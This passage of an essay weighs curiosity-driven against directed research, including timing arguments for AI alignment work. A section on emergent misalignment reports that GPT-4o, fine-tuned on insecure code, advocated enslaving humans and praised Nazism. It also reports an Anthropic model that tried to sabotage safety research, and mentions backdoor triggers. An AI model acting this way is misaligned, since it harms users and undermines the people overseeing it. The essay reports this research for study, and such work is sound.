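A toy version shows how the theorem is used. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The two exponents undo each other because φ(33) is 20, and 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than a multiple of 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret exponent, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits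 long, whose product no known method can factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

No reviewer in 1763 could have stated this theory of impact, so the case supports the first premise about as well as any case could. But Cocks was working on a definite problem. His colleague James Ellis had already shown that public encryption keys were possible in principle, and the agency wanted a practical method. Cocks looked for one in mathematics that other people had developed for its own sake, and he found what he needed 210 years after Euler had published it.

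The second case developed faster. In the mid-1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock was studying the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park to learn how organisms live there. In 1966 he and his student Hudson Freeze collected a bacterium that thrives at about 70°C, and in 1969 they named it *Thermus aquaticus*. In 1976 Alice Chien, David Edgar and John Trela isolated the enzyme that copies the bacterium's DNA, and it kept working at temperatures that destroy most enzymes.

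In 1983 Kary Mullis, at the biotechnology company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA. A technician heats the sample until the two strands of DNA separate, then cools it so that short pieces of DNA called primers can attach at either end of the chosen stretch. An enzyme then builds a new partner for each strand. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. The first enzyme Cetus used broke down at each heating, so someone had to add more in every cycle. The enzyme from Brock's bacterium survived the heat, so laboratories could easily automate the improved method after Cetus scientists reported it in 1988.

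Brock certainly did not foresee this, but it is less clear how much depended on him. PCR already worked, though laboriously, and by then its developers knew exactly what sort of enzyme they wanted. If Brock had never gone to Yellowstone, Cetus could have paid someone to search hot springs for it. But the company might not have known that hot springs were worth searching, and as it happened, it could get the bacterium from a public culture collection.

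### What Hindsight and TRACES counted

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know which of its research had proved useful. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, reports the results. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapons and other systems, including missiles, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They compared each with an older system that did roughly the same job, looked for science or technology that the older one had not used, and traced it back through documents and interviews to the people who had the idea. They identified 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. A longer search would perhaps have found two to three times as many.

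Of these events, 61% had a specific system requirement as their objective. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science in a 1967 article in *Science*. They classified only 0.3% of the total as undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected science, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a chemical technique for trapping reactive molecules). All five originated in research without a practical mission. About 70% of the events it traced were research of this kind, 20% were research with a mission, and 10% were development.

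The studies differ most obviously in the time they covered. Hindsight counted only contributions made after the Second World War, and many of its systems dated from around 1960. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and placed the peak of undirected research between 20 and 30 years before an innovation. Roughly 70% of the undirected events had happened by 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission research. Hindsight therefore covered a period when the relevant undirected research was mostly complete. Its own figures support this, since directed basic research took about nine years to be used in a system, while some undirected research took 20 or more.

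The TRACES figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a 20-year cutoff matters. Out of 100 events in the TRACES proportions, about 21 of the 70 undirected events and 12 of the 20 with a mission would fall within the last 20 years. If all 10 development events did too, the undirected share would drop from 70% to just under half. That is still far above 0.3%, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

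Much of the difference between the findings of Hindsight and TRACES probably comes from how they defined "undirected" research. Hindsight treated research as directed if it began with a problem and ended with a report to whoever had that problem. Undirected research began with an observation and ended with a report to other scientists. In practice, the Hindsight teams used the term for small projects that did not clearly belong to any programme coordinated by an agency with a mission. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that these definitions were arbitrary and described only the two ends of a spectrum. TRACES classed research as having a mission only if it served a specific application, and as undirected if the motive was understanding, without special regard for use.

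A lot of science lies between those definitions. The scientific work used in the most weapon systems included information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistors. Hindsight's teams found that most of the research in each of these areas had been independent of any particular weapon, but that the people guiding it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced. Such work tends to count as directed under Hindsight's rules because it belonged to a programme with a purpose, but some of it could count as undirected under the TRACES rules because it served no specific application.

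The choice of cases affected the results in the same way. Hindsight looked at improvements to existing kinds of military equipment and left out everything the older model had already used, including the work of Newton and Maxwell. TRACES looked at new inventions and counted only the work that came before each one appeared, so it left out later engineering. Each study answered its own question fairly, with a result that happened to suit the agency that paid for it.

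Neither count measured foresight directly, but Hindsight, which people usually cite against the first premise, produced two observations that favour it. The study's designers worked backwards from finished weapons because, in their experience, people who contribute basic knowledge are seldom aware of many of its eventual uses. And when the teams looked into a sample of scientific contributions from outside the recognized experts, they found a pattern in which the researcher's peers had known about the work and disagreed sharply about whether the approach had merit. The researcher had then left the group and found money elsewhere.

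### Comroe and Dripps, and a failed repetition

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976), in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, set out to replace anecdotes with data. They chose ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery, and asked what doctors had needed to learn before each became possible. With many consultants, they selected 529 key papers. Of these, 41% reported research done without a clinical goal, and Comroe and Dripps classified 62% as basic research.

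Those two percentages differ because Comroe and Dripps called research basic whenever the investigator was looking for the mechanism behind an effect. By that definition, a cardiologist studying how a drug lowers her patients' blood pressure is doing basic research, although she could state a theory of impact in one sentence. Only the 41% is relevant to the unpredictability argument, and it implies that most of the key papers had a clinical purpose.

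In *Basic Research and Health* (2003), Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study and concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Comroe and Dripps had relied on expert judgment to decide which papers were key, and other people could not reconstruct those decisions. When Grant, Green and Mason instead analysed publication data on the intensive care of newborn babies, they put the share of basic research at between 2% and 21%. They studied a different branch of medicine with a different method, so their figure does not simply replace Comroe and Dripps's 62%. But if the share can be anywhere from 2% to 62% depending on who counts and how, a funder should not base a budget on it.

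### The projects that went nowhere

All of these studies also began with successes and traced their origins. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that it studied research whose results were "known unequivocally to have been utilized". Such studies can show where successes came from but not how often each kind of research succeeds.

Undirected research can produce most breakthroughs because there is more of it, even if each project is less likely to succeed. Suppose a country funds 1,000 undirected projects, of which 20 lead to breakthroughs, and 100 directed projects, of which 5 do. A historian who studies the 25 breakthroughs will correctly report that 80% came from undirected research, even though only 2% of undirected projects succeeded, compared with 5% of directed ones.

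To compare success rates, the historian has to know how common each kind of research was to begin with. If undirected work makes up a share s of the breakthroughs and a share b of the projects, its success rate relative to directed work is

[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

In the example, this is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4, the same as the ratio of 2% to 5%. By the same formula, the 41% figure from Comroe and Dripps means little unless we know what share of all the relevant research had no clinical goal. If the share was a fifth, that research was almost three times as likely as the rest to produce a key paper, but if it was two thirds, it was about a third as likely.

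Flexner, Ngo and anyone else who reasons from famous successes infer that undirected projects are the best bet because most breakthroughs were undirected. The example shows only that this conclusion doesn't follow. It doesn't prove that directed research is better, even with the invented numbers. If the average undirected breakthrough is worth more than two and a half times as much as the average directed one, undirected projects are still the better investment. The directed projects may also have succeeded only because of earlier undirected ones, as Cocks's work depended on Euler's. In that case, a funder who moved all her money to directed projects would eventually see their success rate fall.

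Hindsight also came close to measuring a success rate in one respect. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology over the period, while industry and other agencies had spent about $6 billion. Work that the department had supported directly or indirectly produced 95% of the new knowledge in the weapons, compared with the little over 60% that would be expected if usefulness had nothing to do with who paid. A funder who wants a particular thing apparently gets more of it by paying for it than by waiting for it to come out of other work. But the comparison favors the department, because the other $6 billion was often meant to produce things other than weapons, and nobody counted those.

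In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) started with more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health had awarded over 27 years, including those that led to no patent, and looked for links to patents. About 10% of the grants produced a patent directly, and about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited, often a patent owned by someone else. They found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and how likely patents were to cite its results.

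This is better evidence than any of the backward-looking studies, and it supports neither side. Basic grants should have done worse than applied grants if they were a poor source of useful results, and better if applied grants screened out the most useful work. The indirect patents suggest that much of the benefit goes to people the original researcher never had in mind, roughly as Polanyi would have predicted. However, a citation can be a formality, and a count of cited grants gives a trivial patent as much weight as a revolutionary one, so the study can't settle whether the rare, enormous payoffs come mostly from basic work. The basic grants also didn't fund useless knowledge in Flexner's sense, since they all came from an agency whose purpose is to improve health.

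### Sarewitz's case for steering

In *Saving Science*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2016) argued against the first premise. He criticised the phrase "the free play of free intellects", which came from Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose 1945 report to the US president shaped American science policy. Sarewitz called the idea that science serves society best when scientists follow their curiosity a beautiful lie. He argued that science advances fastest, and does the most good, when someone steers it towards solving a problem, especially a technological one.

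His main evidence was the American military. Computers, jet aircraft, satellites, lasers and the internet owe much of their early development to the Defense Department, which wanted particular technologies and kept paying until it got them. He also argued that technology exposes false theories, since engineers find out whether a theory about materials is right when the engine runs or fails. Scientists who answer only to each other can go on publishing results that are false or lead nowhere, and he took the many biomedical findings that other laboratories could not reproduce as a sign that this was happening.

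Defenders of undirected science can reply that the military was using knowledge that others had already produced. Even the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering thought it unlikely that people who knew no wave mechanics, and were only looking for a smaller and tougher amplifier, could have invented the transistor. They can add that Sarewitz's list, like Flexner's, is flawed because it includes only successes, and that the Defense Department paid for so much American research in those decades that it would have funded many inventions even if directing research made no difference.

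Steering research toward a practical goal can also fail when the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet. Sarewitz wrote admiringly of the National Breast Cancer Coalition, a patients' group that had grown impatient with academic research and set a deadline of 1 January 2020 for learning how to end the disease. The deadline passed, and breast cancer still kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States.

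Much of the remaining disagreement is about how closely funders should steer research. The military programmes that Sarewitz admired had a purpose, but many of their researchers had a good deal of freedom, and the work on information theory and transistors that ended up in many weapons was not done for any particular weapon. His examples therefore give much more support to asking what a whole programme is for than to asking the same of each project.

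## Curiosity-driven alignment research and the shortage of time

Euler's theorem had no practical use for 210 years, and Brock's bacterium had none for about 20. The ciphers and genetic tests they led to were still worth having, but a method for aligning a very capable AI may not be if it comes late. If developers build a system they cannot control or correct, discovering a year later how to have prevented this would be worth little.

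Someone could therefore accept everything Flexner wrote about useless knowledge and still want alignment researchers to do mostly directed work. That conclusion assumes that little time is left and that curiosity-driven research takes as long to become useful in AI as it did in mathematics and biology. But experiments on language models often take days, and a recent surprising result in alignment led to a lot of further research within months.

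### An experiment left over from another paper

In February 2025, researchers at the non-profit Truthful AI and several other institutions reported that a small amount of training on a narrow task could make a language model broadly malicious. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. It also gave answers that said AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20% rate of such answers on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

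Jan Betley called emergent misalignment a "totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). According to his fuller account in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, his team had submitted a paper on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, and could have published it soon after the conference deadline of 1 October 2024. Instead they spent more than three months on further experiments, mainly to see whether this self-knowledge could reveal backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour. The insecure-code experiment was a low-priority leftover that had already failed once because OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training file.

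When Betley got it to work, he wanted to know whether the model could tell that its code was insecure. He also asked it how aligned it was with human values, though he doesn't know why, and its ratings were much lower than the original model's. He told his colleague and wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and at some point it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

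The team could easily have missed it. With the final wording of that question, only about 5% of answers are misaligned, so a researcher who read ten answers would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Betley can't remember his original wording, so his odds may have been different. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000.

Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described a more orderly investigation to Quanta Magazine. He said the team was already wondering whether a model knows when it is aligned. When the model gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment, the team decided to find out whether the low score was deserved. The two accounts differ on how natural it was to ask about alignment, but in both, nobody predicted the result.

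Requiring a theory of impact for the whole project would not have prevented this discovery. The project's theory of impact was easy to state, since a model that can report its own hidden behaviour would help developers find backdoors. Organizations that ask about impact funded some of the work. Betley and colleagues acknowledge an Open Philanthropy grant to Betley and Evans, and one co-author took part as a MATS fellow. A supervisor who made every experiment serve the stated plan might well have prevented the discovery, because the team needed spare months and the freedom to ask the model a question irrelevant to that plan. The case is therefore a much stronger argument against close supervision than against asking what a project is for.

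### What came of the surprise

By June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI with other training data, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had no safety training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared the models' activations before and after the harmful training and found that it strengthened a feature associated with a "toxic persona". A little further training on harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) surveys work by other researchers, who produced the effect by training a single tiny add-on to a model and connected the effect with methods for making a model forget what it has learned.

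A control experiment by the original team suggests why the effect occurs. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans said his leading explanation is that training changes the character the model plays. An assistant who secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind would be a very strange character, so the model more readily becomes one who is bad in general. He stressed that nobody has a full explanation. In June 2026, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues were still investigating why the misalignment varies so much across questions (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

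The finding has been more useful as a warning than as a source of reliable remedies. Evans's team diluted harmful training data with good data, and the resulting models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. In one case they mixed poisonous seafood recipes with normal recipes for other dishes. Asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A developer who relied on dilution could pass a model as safe without knowing which topics still trigger harmful answers.

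Betley and colleagues concede that their tests may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice. However, Evans told Qureshi about a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, where a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. When Anthropic used the model to help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. So researchers learned something about a plausible danger within about a year and a half of an accidental finding in late 2024, although nobody has shown how much safer this has made any deployed system.

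### Grokking as an earlier accident

Three years before the discovery of emergent misalignment, OpenAI researchers described "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly learns the rule behind them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models memorized the sums but failed on new ones. The two researchers then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found that the models could add.

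The team's leader, Alethea Power, said in a 2022 talk that a colleague had gone on holiday and forgotten to stop the training, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) reported. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) does not mention the accident in its main text. It presents small arithmetic datasets as a convenient place to study how networks generalize. In one experiment, the team trained a network on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network got nearly all of those problems right within 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half.

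Burda and Edwards studied how a model acquires an ability, which is closer to capabilities research than to alignment, but interpretability researchers soon found a use for the result. Nanda trained an even simpler network to do modular addition and found that it converted the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them with trigonometric identities. He also found that this general method had been forming gradually while the network still seemed only to memorize. If the same is true of larger models, there might be signs of an ability inside the model before it suddenly appears. This remains uncertain because researchers studied only extremely small networks, and a team at MIT that trained many of them on this kind of arithmetic could interpret only about 40% of the algorithms it found.

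Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that grokking deserves so much attention for its own sake. It mostly occurs on small artificial datasets, and attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. They think explaining such an oddity in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. The benefits of studying grokking came as by-products, including better ways to track what a network is learning and a more stable version of a standard function. They accept that research impact is hard to estimate, but deny that it is entirely random. They advise researchers to ask whether an explanation would apply beyond the oddity that prompted it.

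Their criticism also weakens the claim that reasoning about impact leads researchers to neglect this kind of work. By June 2025, the papers that introduced grokking and two similar curiosities together had 7,272 citations.

The two accidents show that when an idle question leads to a useful finding, other researchers can start building on it within months. Two cases are not enough to tell how often idle questions lead to such findings, and Betley suspects that other researchers come very close to interesting findings without noticing.

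### The long bet on agent foundations

Agent foundations research does not produce useful results as quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much to start the field, wanted to replace the basic concepts people use to think about agents. Most theories of rational choice treat an agent as if it were outside its world. A chess program nearly fits this description, because it can represent the whole board and no move can alter the program. A robot in a building does not fit it, because the robot is smaller than the world it reasons about and its actions could change its own hardware. MIRI calls such an agent embedded.

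In 2018, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* set out why this work might matter and why a link-by-link theory of impact would misrepresent it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Current concepts of agency do not transfer well to agents that are part of their world.
2. Developers who build powerful AI while relying on confused concepts will be in a bad position to understand it or trust its behaviour.
3. Researchers who are only trying to make AI more capable probably won't clear up the confusion, because trial and error can succeed without understanding. Evolution produced human brains that way.
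4. Therefore, some people should work on the confusion directly.

MIRI's argument for studying these puzzles does not identify an accident that a particular theorem would prevent. MIRI warned that people who see the puzzles purely as a strategy for reducing risk are tempted to link each one to a specific failure. They might then wrongly suppose that MIRI fears a future system that is "too Bayesian", or expects engineers to write AI in second-order logic. A researcher who feels she must supply such a link may also change the puzzle to fit it. MIRI thought that a practical outlook makes people more likely to rely on shaky premises to reach firm conclusions early, whereas curiosity encourages them to recheck their assumptions.

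This is an argument against requiring researchers to connect each puzzle directly to a danger, but not against having a theory of impact. MIRI said that curiosity was not the ultimate reason for the work, and its four steps are a theory of impact for a research area. A funder could accept them without asking researchers to justify each puzzle, but she would have trouble deciding when to stop funding the work. The probe from the first section would visibly fail if it caught no more deception than cheaper methods, but no experiment shows that a field has become less confused about agency.

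MIRI later became discouraged. In December 2020 it announced that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, though much of that work was unpublished and separate from the puzzles about embedded agents. In January 2024 it ranked policy and public communication above research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgment was about the deadline as well as the research, so MIRI could have been right in 2018 about which concepts were confused and still have run out of time to fix them.

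Ngo and other defenders still favour such work. Some argue that hardly anyone has tried to develop a deep theory of intelligence, while much effort has gone into improving neural networks. They add that motion also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton. Sceptics suspect that intelligence looks complicated because it is, and warn that a theory deep enough to explain agents might also help people build more capable ones. So far the work has had little bearing on how companies align the models they sell.

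### Topics that came back into fashion

Christopher Potts of Stanford gives a different reason for patience in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He has watched several dismissed subjects become central to AI. Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Language generation was a niche topic and now practically defines the field. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest subject "seemingly overnight in 2022". Potts is therefore wary of steering anyone away from a topic that could prove important.

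These reversals show that a reviewer shouldn't trust her sense of what is fashionable, but they offer less support for research without a foreseeable use. The uses of a machine that wrote fluent English were easy to foresee. Although people doubted that the methods would work, researchers could have given a good theory of impact to a funder who asked only for that. His list also leaves out the topics that stayed obscure.

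Potts acknowledges that interpretability, his own field, has not yet produced a safety success he can point to. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find the circuit responsible. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the longer term, because he expects such tests to stop working eventually.

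### How a deadline changes the comparison

An invented example shows how much depends on the time available. Suppose that a curiosity-driven project will eventually produce a benefit of 10 units, after an average delay of 20 years, and a directed project will produce 2 units after an average of 2 years. Suppose also that each delay follows an exponential distribution, so that a project that hasn't yet paid off is always equally likely to do so in the coming year. A benefit that arrives after the deadline is worth nothing. If a project is worth V, its average delay is m years, and t years remain, its expected value is

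V × (1 − e^(−t/m)).

| Years left | Curiosity-driven project | Directed project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.21 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 3.93 | 1.99 |
| 20 | 6.32 | 2.00 |

The directed project is slightly better with 3 years left, the two are equal at about 3.7 years, and the curiosity-driven project is better with 5 years left. So even a project that takes 20 years on average can be the better choice with only 5 years left, if its benefit is large enough and it has some chance of succeeding early.

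That chance comes from the exponential distribution, which suits a lucky observation better than a theory built in stages. Betley's question could have exposed something in any week, but a mathematician who needs four theorems in sequence must prove the first three before the last. Suppose the curiosity-driven project can't pay off for 5 years and then takes another 15 on average. Its average delay is still 20 years, but it is worth nothing if only 5 years are left, and the directed project is worth more until the time left reaches a little over 8 years.

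A shorter average delay can also reverse the result. If the curiosity-driven project takes only 5 years on average, with no minimum wait, it beats the directed one at any deadline. The discovery of emergent misalignment suggests that some exploratory work on language models is at least that fast. Agent foundations looks more like the project with several stages, so a funder who applies one rule to all curiosity-driven research would misjudge one of the two.

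### Disputed forecasts and faster research

Nobody knows when the deadline will come, or whether there will be a single one. People who extrapolate from AI's recent progress often expect systems that can largely automate AI research within a few years. Sceptics reply that much of the evidence comes from software tasks, where a model can quickly check whether it succeeded, and that progress elsewhere may be slower. The ranking of the two projects in the example reverses within the two-to-five-year range that most concerns the DeepMind team.

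A funder who is unsure of the deadline should weigh the plausible deadlines by their probability rather than plan for the shortest. If she thinks 3 years and 20 years are equally likely, the curiosity-driven project in the original example is worth 3.86 on average and the directed one 1.78. She would have to be more than 96% confident in the 3-year deadline to prefer the directed project, because it is worth only slightly more than the other if time is short and much less if time is long. With the 5-year minimum wait, the threshold falls to about 74%. It would fall further if she thought that other people would make the same discovery anyway given the longer deadline, or that extra help matters more when time is short.

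AI systems that speed up research change the calculation again, because each project's value depends on how much research people can finish before the deadline. If AI made both projects four times as fast and 3 years remained, the curiosity-driven project would be worth 4.51 and the directed one 2.00. But the same systems would probably speed up capabilities research too. If they brought the deadline forward from 3 years to 9 months, the two effects would cancel out, and the curiosity-driven project would again be worth 1.39 and the directed one 1.55.

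AI may also help directed research more than curiosity-driven research, because projects with a clear measure of success are easier to hand over. If AI made only the directed project four times as fast, that project would stay ahead until about 4.5 years instead of 3.7, but its value still could never exceed 2.

Some researchers might decide to leave the slow conceptual problems until AI can solve them in a few weeks. They would then have to judge answers to questions they had not understood well enough to answer. The systems supplying those answers might also be misaligned, like the model that tried to sabotage the Anthropic safety research it was supposed to be helping with.

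## Research taste that cannot be put into words

Jan Betley doesn't know why he asked his insecure-code model how aligned it was with human values, although the question helped his team discover emergent misalignment. He may simply have been lucky. Or his earlier experiments may have taught him which questions are worth asking without teaching him to explain why. Researchers call this kind of skill *research taste*, and it gives critics of impact requirements another argument:

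1. Good researchers know more about which problems are promising than they can say.
2. An impact requirement counts only what they say, so it discards the rest of what they know.
3. Therefore, an impact requirement leads to worse choices of research.

This argument is awkward to combine with Flexner's. He thought nobody could foresee the benefits of the best research, but on this argument good researchers do foresee something and can't explain it. A critic can hold both views if researchers with good taste can recognize that a problem will be scientifically fruitful without knowing what anyone will use the answer for. But then their taste gives a funder little evidence that the work will make AI safer, unless fruitful science tends to do that.

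How much the requirement worsens a researcher's choice of ideas depends on how good her hunches are. Suppose she has ten ideas whose true value follows a bell curve, and her hunches have a correlation of r with that value, where 0 means the hunches are useless and 1 means they are perfect. If she follows her strongest hunch, she can expect her chosen idea to be about 1.54r standard deviations better than average. If she can choose only among the four ideas she can explain, and those are no better or worse than the others, the expected advantage falls to 1.03r. The requirement therefore lowers the expected value of her choice by about a quarter of a standard deviation if r is 0.5, but only a twentieth if r is 0.1. If explainable ideas also tend to be slightly better, the requirement could improve the choices of someone with poor hunches.

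Funders can also use knowledge that nobody has written down. MATS let a mentor's assessment count for more than the score on a scholar's research plan, and some funders back people because of their track record. The argument therefore applies mainly to funders who judge only the written case.

### Faces, fingers and good problems

Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully express. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi argued that they rely on the eyes, nose and mouth without focusing on them, because their attention is on the whole face. He thought skills work the same way. A pianist relies on her fingers while attending to the music, and may stumble if she starts attending to her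 fingers.

Polanyi believed that scientists recognize good problems through a sense they cannot put into words. He took up a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: if you know what you are looking for, you have no problem to solve, and if you don't know, you can't expect to find it. Since scientists do make discoveries, he concluded that they can sense that some clues belong together before they can say what connects them, and that this sense guides their search even though it can mislead them.

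Polanyi's example of the face also suggests a weakness in the argument against impact requirements. He noted that the police could get a witness who couldn't describe a face unaided to communicate much of what she knew about it by asking her to choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, researchers turned them into a training programme. A form that asked the nurses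 to justify their judgement would have missed these cues, so the argument's second premise is true of a bad form but less true of an interviewer who asks about specific cases.

### How Olah and Nanda describe taste

In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to establish mechanistic interpretability, describes taste as the ability to pick good problems and good ways of attacking them. He distinguishes it from technique, the skill of carrying out the work, which includes programming and training models. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop. The exercise he recommends most is writing a list of research ideas and having a mentor rate them.

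Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, uses "taste" more broadly, to mean the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher whenever a decision has no obvious answer. Researchers use it to choose a problem, decide which anomalies to pursue, and judge whether an experiment will give a convincing or ambiguous result. Nanda includes explicit conceptual frameworks as well as gut feeling, so on his account researchers could put a good part of taste into words. He thinks talent matters, but that people mostly learn taste, through practice, feedback and mentoring.

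Nanda also sorts research skills by how long the feedback takes. A researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether she has run and debugged an experiment properly, within weeks whether she was right to change direction, and within months whether an idea was good. He advises beginners to work first on the skills with faster feedback. He wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* for interpretability researchers and hoped it would be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that".

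Olah's exercise gives students faster feedback on their ideas, since a mentor can rate a list of them in an afternoon. But a student learns from the ratings whether she agrees with her mentor, so she could become very good at predicting his opinions and inherit his mistakes.

### When giving reasons makes a judgement worse

Requiring a researcher to explain her choice of project might make her choose less well, just as a pianist can play worse when she watches her fingers. That would be a worse effect than leaving her tacit knowledge out of account.

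The most famous evidence for this is a study of strawberry jam. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five jams of varying quality that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their major. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that the control group's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11, or almost none, for the students who gave reasons.

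Wilson and Schooler's other experiment involved a choice with real consequences. They gave 243 students detailed information about nine psychology courses and compared their preferences with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. One group only read the information, another wrote down reasons for wanting or not wanting to take each course, and a third rated how much each piece of information affected their decision. The students who rated the information showed less preference for the better courses than those who only read it. The students who gave reasons did not differ significantly from the readers in how they rated the courses, but both groups were less likely than the readers to register for the highly rated ones. The effect was larger among the students who rated the information.

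Wilson and Schooler proposed that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. They also proposed that rating many attributes can make people's judgements more moderate, so they distinguish less between good options and bad ones. If alignment researchers behave similarly, someone who has to state a theory of impact may choose the project whose benefit is easiest to state, and reviewers who score proposals on many criteria may give them all middling marks.

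The results may not apply to researchers. Most participants tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have relied on faded memories. Newell and Shanks point out that five people in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to prove much. The students also had no vocabulary for jam, whereas researchers spend years learning to talk about experiments. Wilson and Schooler noted that analysing reasons did not change the decisions of more knowledgeable people, which weakens the study as a defence of experts.

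Newell and Shanks don't discuss an exact replication of the jam experiment, but a later study by the psychologist Nalini Ambady is similar. Participants watched ten-second clips of teachers and judged how effective they were. Those who spent a minute listing reasons before each judgement did much worse than those who judged immediately, after a minute's wait, or while counting backwards in nines. In a study by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

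Some psychologists made a bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after deliberating, because they keep thinking about the problem unconsciously. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, reported further failures to reproduce the effect, and an experiment with almost 400 people found no benefit from distraction. These results undermine any defence of taste that assumes unconscious thought is better than deliberation, but they don't refute Wilson and Schooler, who studied the effect of giving reasons.

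Most of these experiments measured the quality of a judgement by its agreement with other people's opinions. Newell and Shanks say that very few studies show that giving reasons makes choices objectively worse. So the evidence supports only the claim that asking for reasons can change a judgement and sometimes makes it less accurate, mostly among people who are not experts in what they are judging.

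### Where intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were excellent. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but reached the same answer. Kahneman and Klein adopted the view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A situation contains a cue, and the cue brings to mind something the expert learned from similar situations. Intuition therefore deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

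- The environment is regular enough to contain cues that really do predict what will happen.
- The expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is rapid and clear.

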